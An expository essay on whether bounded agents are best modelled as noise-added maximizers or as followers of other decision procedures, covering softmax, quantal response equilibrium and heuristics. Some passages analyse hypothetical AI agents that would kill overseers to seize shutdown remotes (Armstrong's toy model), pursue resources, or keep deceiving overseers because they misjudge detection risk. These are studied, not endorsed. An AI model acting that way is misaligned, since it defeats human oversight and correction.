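# Bounded Agents as Noisy Maximizers or as Followers of Different Decision Procedures

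## What are the two ways of modelling an agent that is not perfectly rational?

A model agent is a simplified stand-in for something that makes choices, such as a shopper, a firm, an animal or an AI system. Economists, game theorists and AI researchers build such agents by writing down what the agent can do, what it knows, what it wants and how it chooses, and then working out what happens when it acts, alone or among others. Most commonly, the agent maximizes, which means it scores every available option and takes the one with the highest score. Real decision-makers fall short of this. A modeller can allow for that either by keeping the maximizer and adding random mistakes to its choices, or by having the agent decide in some other way, such as by a rule of thumb or out of habit. The literature calls both kinds of agent boundedly rational, so a modeller who has tried one can mistakenly assume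 that it covers the other.

### The maximizer and Simon's objection

A maximizer scores all its options with a single utility function, which puts a number on how much the agent wants each outcome. When outcomes are uncertain the score is an average. If an option $P$ leads to outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its expected utility is

$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i)$$

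and the maximizer takes the option with the largest $V$. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent chooses as though it were computing $V$ whenever its preferences meet a few conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two options, and must do so without going round in circles. No option may be infinitely better than another. And blending two options with the same third option must not change which of the two the agent prefers.

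The theorem describes the pattern of an agent's choices but not the steps that produce them. Many economists, following Milton Friedman, were content to say that people behave as if they maximized, and left the question of how people really decide to others.

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, thought it was an economist's problem. In 1934 and 1935 he was studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies in charge agreed on what the playgrounds were for but still quarrelled over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. The textbook answer in economics was to shift money until the last dollar did as much good on one side as on the other. The managers couldn't do this, Simon recalled in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), his Nobel lecture, because nobody had any measure of how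 much good a dollar did.

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) makes the complaint in its general form. A maximizer has to know, or be able to work out, what can follow from each option, put a definite value on every outcome, and compare outcomes of quite different kinds on one scale. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people do, or could do, these computations in any choice of real complexity. In chess, for example, eight moves by each side from a middle-game position can go about $10^{24}$ ways. By searching only for moves that led to clearly won positions, Simon had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of the two positions he tried. He called choosing sensibly within such limits bounded rationality.

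A faster computer does not remove the difficulty. Computing a choice takes time, so, as Russell and Subramanian pointed out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), no perfectly rational agent exists in any nontrivial environment. A chess program may be certain to find the right move but take $10^{50}$ times too long to do it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the same point about an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. To maximize output, the AI would have to foresee everything that might get in its way, and each fix would bring a new hazard, without end. Replacing wooden parts with metal because of termites, for example, introduces rust. The paper concludes that such an AI would almost certainly never be in a position to exterminate humanity. That does not follow, because the AI would only have to remove enough obstacles, not all of them. The argument does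 rule out an exact maximizer, but an approximate one might still be a fair description of a capable machine, depending on what "approximate" means.

### Why simulated AIs tend to be maximizers

Much of the work on this question uses agent-based simulation. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer (2025) describe this as a computational method for representing individuals' behaviour to study social phenomena. The programmer writes a rule of behaviour for each agent, puts many agents into a shared environment, runs the program step by step and observes the combined result of their actions, such as a price, a traffic jam or a crash.

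In economics, the people who build such simulations have mostly followed Simon. According to *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020), the agents of standard theory go wrong only because they lack information, while simulated agents may fail to use information they already have and learn mostly from experience rather than from foresight. Steinbacher, Raddant and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior*, review work on building agents from heuristics and using laboratory experiments to improve them.

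Researchers on AI risk, by contrast, tend to model agents as maximizers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes an expected utility maximizer and calls this the standard assumption about instrumental rationality (choosing good means to one's ends) in the machine learning and AI safety literatures. The assumption is attractive partly because nobody knows what a future AI will want. Maximization is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, so a modeller can leave the goals open and still derive behaviour. It is also convenient. Simon observed that once a theorist assumes perfect rationality, the environment alone fixes what the agent does, so the theorist can predict behaviour without empirical study. This suits work on future AI systems, which cannot be studied empirically because they do not exist yet.

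Some researchers also believe that capable machines will become maximizers, or close to it. Omohundro argued in *Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improving systems will try to make their actions approximate rational economic behaviour, and in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) he cited the expected utility theorem in support. The theorem alone does not establish this, because it applies only to agents whose preferences already meet its conditions. Proponents usually add that agents who violate the conditions can fall into sure losses, and that training or competition will eliminate them. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument but keeps the assumption for the sake of his analysis.

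We can quickly draw conclusions about how a maximizer will behave. Most goals need physical and computing resources, and more resources usually allow better outcomes. Systems with very different goals will therefore share subgoals related to resources, as Omohundro put it in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The AI safety literature calls these convergent instrumental goals.

### Armstrong's boxes

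The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this reasoning in a post titled *Toy model*. The simplest version has two agents and some boxes. Agent A wants exactly one box pushed onto a flagged square, while agent B gets a reward for every box that lands there. If B is rational enough and A is limited, B runs A over and then pushes the boxes in one by one.

Armstrong then expands the scene to include two A agents, each holding a remote control. One remote can switch off any B agent, and the other can replace a B agent's goal. Whoever runs over an A gets its remote. Winged shoes make their owner faster, and a crystal ball helps its owner predict the others. B comes in four versions: the original, one with the exact opposite goal, one that shares A's goal of a single box, and one whose only aim is to keep the A agents safe.

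Armstrong reasons in prose about what each version would do, without running code. The original B wants to eliminate the A agents, and so does its opposite if they threaten its goal. The version that shares A's goal would also kill them if it saw any chance of their shutting it down before the job was finished. Even the protector would kill one A agent if it expected the A agents to take dangerous risks later and could save the other that way. Armstrong calls these results only mildly supportive of convergence, because they depend so much on the particular situation. He gets a stronger result when he puts all four versions on the board together. Every version except the protector then wants to kill both A agents and hold both remotes, while the protector wants to kill one so that it can use the remote against its rivals.

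An imperfect agent on this board could either look for the best action and sometimes err at random, or follow a different decision procedure. Armstrong suggests the first approach for the A agents, who would occasionally press a random button on their remotes. The B agents have almost no limits, and every prediction about them comes from asking which action would best serve their goal. One could make a B fallible in the same way by having it move at random one time in twenty, but it would still head for the remotes the other nineteen times. A B of the second kind might have learned, from long repetition, to walk to the nearest box and push it to the flag. It would never consider the remotes, because it doesn't weigh options at all, and it might or might not flatten an A that stood in the way. Adding random errors to Armstrong's B would not produce this agent. A toy model can't show which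 of the two a real AI would resemble.

### Two repairs, and a house for sale

A noise-added maximizer compares utilities as a perfectly rational agent does, but its choice is subject to random error. This is the smaller of the two changes to the rational model. Common versions are epsilon-greedy, in which the agent picks at random in a small share of cases, and softmax, in which worse options are less likely to be chosen. In *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, for example, Qian, Storkey and He (2026) measure an agent's irrationality by how much value it loses when its action falls short of the best one. They end by proposing to model an AI agent's action as the rational action plus a random deviation bounded by their measures, and they suggest using such agents to simulate financial markets and cities.

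Some similar repairs also treat the agent as maximizing something but add no randomness. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a bounded AI reliably rules out an option only if another beats it by more than a fixed margin. Economists often add the cost of searching or thinking to the agent's problem. Simon's lecture describes management scientists who used a model of a factory's costs simple enough to compute the best production plan exactly, and then applied that plan in the real factory.

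The more drastic way is structural change, which replaces the decision procedure, the steps by which the agent gets from its situation to an action. The new procedure might be satisficing (taking the first option that is good enough), a habit, a fixed rule, or a learned policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions produced by training. Russell and Subramanian's proposal for AI also belongs here. They ask which program does best on a given machine in a given environment, and their definition doesn't require that program to score its options.

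Simon's everyday example of selling a house shows the difference if we add a timetable. The seller gets an offer of $14,000 on Monday, $16,000 on Wednesday and $25,000 on Friday (in 1955 prices). Every buyer will wait until the weekend for an answer, and the seller cares only about the money.

A maximizer waits, compares the three offers and takes $25,000. A noise-added maximizer makes the same comparison and usually takes $25,000 too, but occasionally slips and sells to Wednesday's buyer, or even to Monday's. A satisficer who has decided beforehand that $15,000 is acceptable turns Monday's buyer down, sells on Wednesday for $16,000 and never hears Friday's offer. A neighbour who learns only that the house sold for $16,000 cannot tell whether the seller slipped or satisficed. If the same week were repeated a hundred times, though, the noise-added maximizer would mostly get $25,000 and the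 satisficer would get $16,000 every time.

### The claim

Here, a conclusion is a prediction that a modeller draws from a model, either about outcomes, such as who gets the house, or about the effect of a policy. A conclusion is robust to noise if it still holds when the agents' choices contain random error, and robust to structural change if it still holds when the agents decide by a different procedure. Neither kind of robustness is all or nothing, so a modeller has to say how much noise, or which other procedures, the conclusion holds under.

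The claim to be tested is that robustness to noise does not imply robustness to structural change.

The house example shows that the implication can fail. Under epsilon-greedy or softmax error, Friday's buyer is the most likely to get the house at every level of noise except pure chance, but with a satisficing seller, Friday's buyer has no chance. Conclusions about policies can fail in the same way. If a new rule made estate agents collect the week's offers and present them to the seller highest first, it wouldn't change the price a maximizer gets, or the average price a noisy maximizer gets, provided the errors don't depend on the order of the offers. But it would raise the satisficer's price from $16,000 to $25,000. A modeller who had tried only noisy maximizers, at every level of noise, would have been fairly confident that the rule had no effect on the average price.

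A single such case, even a made-up one, is enough to refute an inference, but it shows very little about how often the inference fails in models that people actually use. Most conclusions could still survive most changes of procedure, and some plainly do. For example, Monday's buyer will probably go home without a house whichever of the three sellers is in charge. Simon allowed that satisficers who keep adjusting their standards might in the long run choose as well as optimizers, once the cost of searching is counted. He also quoted the economist Gary Becker, a supporter of maximization, on the most familiar prediction in economics, that people buy less of a thing when its price goes up. Becker thought this happens largely because the price change alters what people can afford, and that a wide range of decision rules, some of them quite irrational, would produce the same result.

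## What do the standard noise models assume about the agent?

Modellers who add noise to a maximizer mostly use one of two formulas. An epsilon-greedy agent takes the best option with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks at random from the whole list, which includes the best option. With $n$ options and one clear best,

$$P(\text{best}) = 1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad P(\text{each other option}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

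A softmax agent chooses option $i$, which has utility $u_i$, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Many authors use $1/T$ instead, write it as λ, β or α, and call it precision, inverse temperature or rationality.

Here are both formulas at work on three options worth 10, 5 and 0:

| | Worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
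| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Softmax, T = 5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Softmax, T = 100 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.317 |

The epsilon-greedy agent chooses the worthless option as often as the middling one. Raising the middling option's value from 5 to 9.99 would not change that row, because the formula depends only on which option is best. Softmax depends on the gaps between utilities, so the agent chooses an option less often the further its utility falls below the best. At temperature 1, it takes the middling option about 150 times as often as the worthless one. Adding 100 to all three utilities leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but doubling the utilities has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a temperature of 1 can't be interpreted without knowing the units of utility.

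In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, programmers often deliberately add epsilon-greedy errors so that the learner finds out what the neglected options are worth. Qian and colleagues point out that Sunehag and Hutter's axioms for rational learning agents exclude such a learner.

### Two derivations of softmax

The idea of modelling imperfect choice as random choice came from psychology. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces it to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. Their answers depended on the difference in strength, but were somewhat random when the difference was small. Economists turned this into the random utility model. The agent chooses the option with the highest $u_i + e_i$, where $u_i$ is the utility of option $i$ and $e_i$ is a random error drawn afresh for each option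 and each choice.

Softmax follows if the errors are independent and all have the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that a Gumbel error falls below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x/T})$. Suppose that option $i$, error included, comes out at $v$. The agent picks it if every other option comes out lower. Multiplying the probability of that by the density of option $i$ at $v$, and integrating over all values of $v$, gives

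$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, e^{-(v-u_i)/T} \prod_{j} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(v-u_j)/T}\right) dv$$

Now write $S$ for $\sum_j e^{u_j/T}$ and substitute $t = e^{-v/T}$. The integral becomes

$$P(i) = e^{u_i/T} \int_0^\infty e^{-tS}\, dt = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{S}$$

which is softmax. From the variance formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, the standard deviation of each error works out at about 1.28 times the temperature. At temperature 1, then, the option worth 5 beats the option worth 10 only when their errors differ by more than 5, which happens about seven times in a thousand. Errors with a normal distribution lead to a similar model called probit, which has no such simple formula.

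The other derivation contains no errors at all. Let the agent choose the probabilities themselves, so as to maximize expected utility plus a bonus for spreading its choices out:

$$\sum_i p_i u_i + T H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is largest when all options are equally likely. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the best probabilities satisfy $u_i - T(\log p_i + 1) = c$, where $c$ is the same for every option. Solving for $p_i$ gives a multiple of $e^{u_i/T}$, which is softmax again.

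It isn't obvious why an agent should want to spread its choices. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, explain the bonus as a saving on thought. Their agent starts with a prior $Q$, the probabilities with which it would choose if it did not deliberate. Deliberation moves it to new probabilities $P$, and the further it moves the more information it has to process. The agent maximizes

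$$\sum_i P_i u_i - T \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

If the prior is uniform, this differs from the entropy version only by a constant. In the example at temperature 5, an agent that does no thinking picks at random and gets 5 on average. An agent that identifies the best option with certainty gets 10, minus 5.5 for the information it used, which leaves 4.5. An agent that chooses by softmax gets 7.9 on average, minus 1.3, which leaves about 6.5, and no other set of probabilities does better.

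An agent that weighs utility against the effort of thinking faces another maximization problem, which is usually harder than the original and also takes thought to solve. Ortega and colleagues avoid this regress by supposing that the agent just tries to maximize utility until something interrupts it. On this account, the trade-off is only an outside observer's description of the agent's behavior.

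They also describe a procedure that produces softmax choices exactly. The agent draws an option at random from its prior and accepts it with probability $e^{(u-u^*)/T}$, where $u^*$ is the highest utility available; otherwise it draws again. At temperature 5, it always accepts the option worth 10, accepts the one worth 5 about 37% of the time, and accepts the one worth 0 about 14% of the time. It needs two draws on average. In a simulation with a million available, the number of options the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion to $1/T$, while each further increase in effort added less utility.

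This agent satisfices with a standard that varies at random. It has to know $u^*$ in advance, but it never compares one option with another. Its choice probabilities are still identical to those of a maximizer with Gumbel errors. The softmax formula therefore specifies how often an agent chooses each option, but not how it decides. A modeller who assumes that the agent maximizes with added noise has to state that assumption separately.

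### A slip, a misjudgement or a change of taste

Someone who prefers coffee to tea gets tea from a drinks machine. They may have pressed the wrong button, which is an error in the action. They may have misremembered how good this machine's coffee is, which is an error in the perceived value. Or they may have wanted tea this time, in which case their utility function varied and they made no mistake.

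Epsilon-greedy suits an agent who sometimes presses the wrong button, as long as this happens equally often whatever is at stake. Softmax suits an agent who misjudges the options or whose tastes change. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) says the error term can represent either the agent's miscalculations or something the agent cares about that the modeller left out. According to Goeree and colleagues, economists more often take the second view.

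Choice frequencies can't show whether the noise comes from mistakes or from varying tastes, because the mathematics is the same for both. The difference matters for policy. Removing tea from a drinks machine would help people who chose it because they misjudged the coffee, but annoy people who wanted tea. The difference also matters for whether to call the agent irrational, because an agent whose tastes vary at random can be a perfect maximizer every time it chooses.

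### What the noise leaves in place

All these models assume the agent has a single underlying utility ranking, even if a passing taste can override it on a given day. In most of them, a better option is never less likely to be chosen than a worse one, every option has some chance of being chosen, and the agent becomes a maximizer as the noise vanishes. The table shows which models have each of these properties. Its last row covers another property, which separates softmax from the rest.

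| | Epsilon-greedy | Softmax | Random utility with independent, identical errors | Softmax with an uneven prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better option never less likely than a worse one | Yes, but all options below the best are equally likely | Yes, and strictly more likely | Yes | No |
| Every option has some chance | Yes, if ε > 0 | Yes | Yes, if errors can be arbitrarily large | Yes, if the prior gives it some |
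| Becomes a maximizer as noise vanishes | As ε falls to 0 | As T falls to 0 | As the errors shrink to 0 | As T falls to 0, if the prior gives the best option some chance |
| Odds between two options do not depend on the others | No | Yes | With Gumbel errors yes, with normal errors no | Yes, if new options leave the prior odds alone |

The exception in the first row comes from Ortega and colleagues' prior. Suppose the agent, without thinking, would take the option worth 5 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. At temperature 5, it takes the option worth 5 about 72% of the time and the better one only 25%. This looks a lot like habit, although utility still affects every choice.

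The same property can fail in a random utility model if the errors follow different distributions for different options. Goeree and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two options, worth 1 and 2. The agent always judges the second correctly, but its error on the first is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so the average error is zero. The first option therefore seems to be worth 3 in 90% of choices, and the agent takes the worse option each time. This agent meets the definition of a maximizer with random, unbiased errors, though few people would call its errors noise. A modeller who claims robustness to noise therefore has to state the distribution of the errors as well as their size.

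### Red buses and blue buses

Under softmax, the odds between two options are

$$\frac{P(i)}{P(j)} = e^{(u_i-u_j)/T}$$

and no other option appears in the expression. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this an axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives: adding an option to the list, or removing one, leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged. Epsilon-greedy violates it. With ε at 0.1 and only the options worth 10 and 5 on the list, the odds between them are 19 to 1. Adding the worthless option raises them to 28 to 1, and adding one worth 12 instead makes them even.

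*Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a University of Chicago lecture handout, derives softmax from Luce's axiom and the requirement that every option has a positive probability of being chosen. Each option gets a weight equal to its odds of being chosen over a fixed reference option. By the axiom, these weights don't depend on which other options are available, so an option's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Since every weight is positive, each can be written as the exponential of some number, which gives the softmax formula.

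That number doesn't have to be the utility the modeller had in mind. Luce's simplest rule uses the payoffs as weights, which gives our three options probabilities of two thirds, one third and zero. Goeree and colleagues point out that the rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and that adding the same amount to every payoff changes the probabilities.

Independence is convenient but often implausible. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the example of a commuter who can go by car or by bus, both of which take equally long. Softmax gives each a probability of one half. Counting red buses and blue buses as separate options lowers the car's probability to one third, although nothing about the journey has changed.

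This problem arises because the model assumes that errors are independent across options. A commuter who overrates the bus this morning will overrate it in either colour. Modellers can group similar options and let their errors be correlated, but a plain softmax agent's choices depend on how finely the options are divided. In a simulation, replacing "run away" with "run north" and "run south" makes the agent more likely to run away.

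### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the value of an option depends on what the other players do, and therefore on their mistakes as well. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built this into an equilibrium. Each player responds noisily to the expected payoffs of the options, and works out those payoffs from correct beliefs about how the others play, noise included. With softmax noise, the probability that player $k$ chooses action $a$ is

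$$p_k(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda \bar u_k(a,\,p_{-k})}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda \bar u_k(b,\,p_{-k})}}$$

where $\bar u_k(a, p_{-k})$ is the action's average payoff against the others' play and $\lambda = 1/T$. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies this for all players at once. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists. As the noise vanishes, it approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

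Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, uses a computer to solve a small game from experiments that Jack Ochs published in 1995. Two players each choose A or B. The first wins 1.114 cents if both choose A, 0.2785 cents if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The second wins 1.114 cents if the choices differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, the first player chooses A half the time and the second chooses A a fifth of the time. The first player chooses A no more often than B, even though A offers the larger prize. If the first player favored either option, the second would have a single best reply, and the players would not be in equilibrium.

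Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second player choose A. At λ = 1.5 the equilibrium conditions are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5\,[1.114q - 0.2785(1-q)]}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5\,[1.114(1-p) - 1.114p]}}$$

Turocy's program finds $p = 0.608$ and $q = 0.411$, which can be checked by hand. When the second player chooses A with probability 0.411, A is worth 0.457 cents to the first player and B is worth 0.164, and softmax turns that gap into a 0.608 probability of choosing A. When the first player chooses A with probability 0.608, A is worth 0.436 cents to the second player and B is worth 0.678, so the second player chooses A with probability 0.411.

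With noise, the first player does lean towards the big prize, as Ochs's subjects did. They chose A in 53%, 57% and 61% of plays in three successive blocks of 16 rounds. In the last four rounds the figure fell to 45.5%, which no quantal response equilibrium of this game can match if the errors are independent and identical. If the first player chose A less than half the time, the second would favour A, and then A would be the first player's better option. Turocy's program fits those four rounds most closely with λ above a million, which amounts to perfect rationality. A quicker estimation method, which Turocy also tried, puts λ at zero, which is pure chance. Four rounds are a small sample, but the two estimates show how fragile a fitted λ can be.

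### The case for noise models

A plain maximizer gives probability zero to every inferior choice, so a single mistake in the data refutes it. Softmax gives every choice some probability, and a researcher can fit it to the data by adjusting one continuous parameter. It also adds few assumptions, since it is the most random of all the ways of choosing that achieve a given average utility. Turocy thinks softmax is most useful for estimating other things, such as how much people dislike risk, while the noise term accounts for their mistakes.

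The models also have a good record in experiments. Haile and colleagues list successes in auctions, bargaining, coordination games and other settings. They quote Colin Camerer and co-authors, who wrote that quantal response equilibrium "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash" and should replace Nash equilibrium as the benchmark.

In the most convincing result that Goeree and colleagues report, the researchers took λ from a different experiment instead of fitting it to the data. In an experiment by Monica Capra and co-authors, two firms chose prices between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sold one unit, while the other had to match that price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Slightly undercutting a rival always pays, so the Nash equilibrium price is 60 whatever the fraction. Subjects charged just under 70 on average when the fraction was 0.2 and 121 when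 it was 0.8. Quantal response equilibrium with that λ predicts 78 and 128. Rivals sometimes price high by mistake, which makes pricing high less costly and so raises prices generally. A model that only scattered prices around 60 would miss this effect.

Other successes are weaker evidence. The Nash equilibrium is one member of the quantal response family, so adding λ cannot make the fit worse. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more, some value of λ fits any cooperation rate below one half. Goeree and colleagues, one of whom co-invented the theory, admit that this is not much of a test. They also report on the centipede game, in which two players alternately choose to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Subjects took the larger share in 7%, 38%, 64% and 75% of the games that reached the first, second, third and fourth stages. The fitted model predicts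 16%, 27%, 37% and 69%. These rates also rise, but the third is much too low. To get this fit, the researchers used a version of Luce's ratio rule instead of softmax, because the payoffs double at every stage and softmax would make late choices too precise.

Haile and colleagues proved that if a researcher assumes only that the errors are independent, or only that they are identically distributed, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour that gives every action some chance, in any finite game. Goeree and colleagues reply that virtually all applications assume both, and that the theory then makes predictions that can fail, as they did in Ochs's last four rounds. This is a fair defence of the applications, but it also means that much of the theory's predictive power comes from an assumption about errors that needs its own evidence.

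### Errors that are not random

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the practical appeal of softmax, which AI researchers often fit to human choices to infer what people want. But they object that people depart from the maximizer in systematic ways. People respond to the wording of a choice, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and settle for what is good enough.

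The wording of a choice is perhaps the clearest case. Two descriptions of the same options give the same utilities, so softmax predicts the same choices under both, at every temperature. A modeller could make the model fit by assigning a different utility to each description, but only after somebody had observed the effect. Success in the laboratory games doesn't answer this objection, because the subjects mostly played for known sums of money, often for many rounds, which gives wording less chance to affect their choices.

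Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people have a single ranking of their options. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find neither better without considering them equally good. Under softmax, a person chooses two options equally often only if the options have equal utility.

Adding known biases to the model one by one would leave out those nobody has discovered yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore favour resource rationality, the idea that many apparent errors come from sensible use of limited time and computing power. Habit, for instance, avoids the time and computation that planning takes. Ortega and colleagues justify the softmax noise model in the same way, so the two approaches overlap. A modeller who starts from limited resources can therefore arrive at an agent that compares its options noisily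 or at one that does not compare them at all, depending on which resource is scarce and how the agent saves it.

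## Which procedures are not a maximizer with noise, and can the difference be observed?

A maximizer, noisy or not, who needs to park in town would compare every space on its price, the walk and the risk of a fine. But a driver can also use at least six procedures that don't require comparing every space.

### Six ways to park

A satisficing driver takes the first parking space that is good enough, as the house seller did with offers, so the choice depends on the order in which spaces turn up. If no space is good enough, the driver lowers the standard and goes round again.

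Take-the-best, which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996, compares two options on one feature at a time. They designed it for judgements such as which of two cities is larger, but it can also be used to choose between car parks. The driver first ranks the features, say price (free or not), then distance (close or not), then shelter (covered or not). If only one car park is free, the driver chooses it and ignores the other features. If both are free, or neither is, the driver compares distance, then shelter if distance is also tied, and guesses if all three features are tied. Theorists call such a procedure lexicographic, because dictionaries order words in the same way.

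Under take-the-best, no amount of closeness or shelter can make up for a worse price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore connects the rule with theories that drop the expected-utility condition that no option may be infinitely better than another. With three yes-or-no features, though, ordinary numbers can represent the rule. A maximizer who gives 4 points for free, 2 for close and 1 for covered makes exactly the same choices. Ordinary numbers can't represent it only when the features vary continuously, like price and distance in a real town.

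A driver with a habit goes where they went before. In the model of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, taking an action in a situation strengthens the link between the two, whatever comes of it. A simple version gives each action $a$ a strength $h(a)$ between 0 and 1 and updates it after every choice:

$$h(a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} h(a) + k\,(1-h(a)) & \text{if the agent took } a \\ h(a) - k\,h(a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

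The constant $k$ sets how fast habits form. The rule does not use rewards. Past actions count even if the agent chose them after careful thought, so someone who compares car parks every day for a month and keeps choosing the same one will end up going there without comparing.

In a full agent, this habit system shares control with another that does learn values. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated such an agent with two actions. At first, action A was rewarded half the time and B never was. After 1,000 trials, they swapped the reward rates. The value-learning system soon preferred B, but the habit system favoured A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time.

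An imitator parks where most other people park, or where someone who seems to have done well parks. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025), in *Noise and Bias*, list imitation among the simple rules that game theorists study, and point out that it may depend on how well the people observed have done in the past. Payoffs can then influence an imitator, but only through what other people earned earlier.

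A fixed rule is simpler still: always use the station car park. The driver's behaviour changes when somebody changes the rule.

A self-driving car might use a learned policy. Engineers reward the car in a simulator for parking well, and training adjusts a network that turns camera images into steering. On the road, the network steers without using the reward. If the council doubles its parking fines, the car will park as before until somebody retrains it, unless the fine is one of the network's inputs. Many such networks end in a softmax over scores, which makes them look like noisy maximizers, but training need not make those scores equal to utilities. Some learned agents, such as those that use Q-learning, do compare values.

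### A maximizer with a wrong model of the world

An agent that scores all its options and takes the best, but bases the scores on false beliefs, is hard to classify. Its mistakes can look random to an observer even if it never makes an error in calculating or choosing.

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, explain this with the example of a politician who gets approval ratings from two polling companies every week. One company asks 900 people and the other asks 100, so the best estimate gives the first poll a weight of 0.9. The politician doesn't know the sample sizes and takes a plain average. If true approval stays at 60%, the best estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and the politician's estimate has one of 2.6. The politician's estimates vary more even though the calculation is the same every week, and the same two poll results would produce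 the same error again.

The extra variability can be far larger than this. In another of their examples, two detectors judge which way a striped patch is tilted from images with a little random noise on each pixel. One detector uses the best template, and the other uses a template with the wrong stripe width. Across 100 noisy images of the same patch, the second detector's response varied 54 times as much as the first's. Neither response would vary without the pixel noise, so the wrong template amplifies existing noise. But wrong models also cause errors without any noise. A program that approximates too crudely how a handwritten 2 looks when rotated will read certain tilted 2s as 3s every time.

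Beck and colleagues conclude that most of the variability in behaviour in complex tasks comes from such approximations. Later experiments on people partly support this. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) reports that people's choices varied mainly because of inference, rather than sensory noise or randomness in picking an action. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, compared a large set of models and also traced much of the variability to how people estimated and used probabilities. But the best-fitting models represent this variability as noise in those steps, so the result does not favour fixed errors over random ones.

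Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the idea to an AI that chooses between honesty and deception. Honesty is worth $V_H$. Deception is worth $V_S$ if it succeeds and $V_F$ if the overseers detect it. The AI prefers deception whenever it puts the chance of detection below

$$p^* = \frac{V_S - V_H}{V_S - V_F}$$

Suppose the three values are 5 for honesty, 10 for successful deception and −10 for failed deception, which makes $p^*$ 25%. The true chance of detection is 60%, but the AI's model of the world cannot represent a chance above 20%. As the overseers catch it, the AI raises its estimate to 20%, which is still below $p^*$, and goes on deceiving. It would do the same if the true chance were 90%.

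The size of the penalty does govern deception under the paper's own formula, contrary to the claim in its highlights. If failure is worth −30 instead of −10, $p^*$ falls to 12.5%, and an AI that has learned to estimate the risk at 20% stops deceiving. Such an agent responds to changes that its model can represent, such as this change in the stakes, but not to other changes.

### The redescription objection

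A sceptic might say that all these agents are noisy maximizers already, if we choose their utilities suitably. The mathematics is on the sceptic's side. Take any agent that chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, where every action has some chance. Give it the utilities $u(a) = T \log \pi(a)$. Softmax then yields

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{u(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{u(b)/T}} = \frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_b \pi(b)} = \pi(a)$$

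because the probabilities sum to one. A driver who out of habit parks illegally on 20% of trips has, at temperature 1, a utility of −1.609 for parking illegally and −0.223 for parking legally. If the probabilities differ from one situation to the next, we let the utilities differ too. Softmax cannot exactly match a procedure that never takes some action, but with a large enough gap in utility it comes as close as we like.

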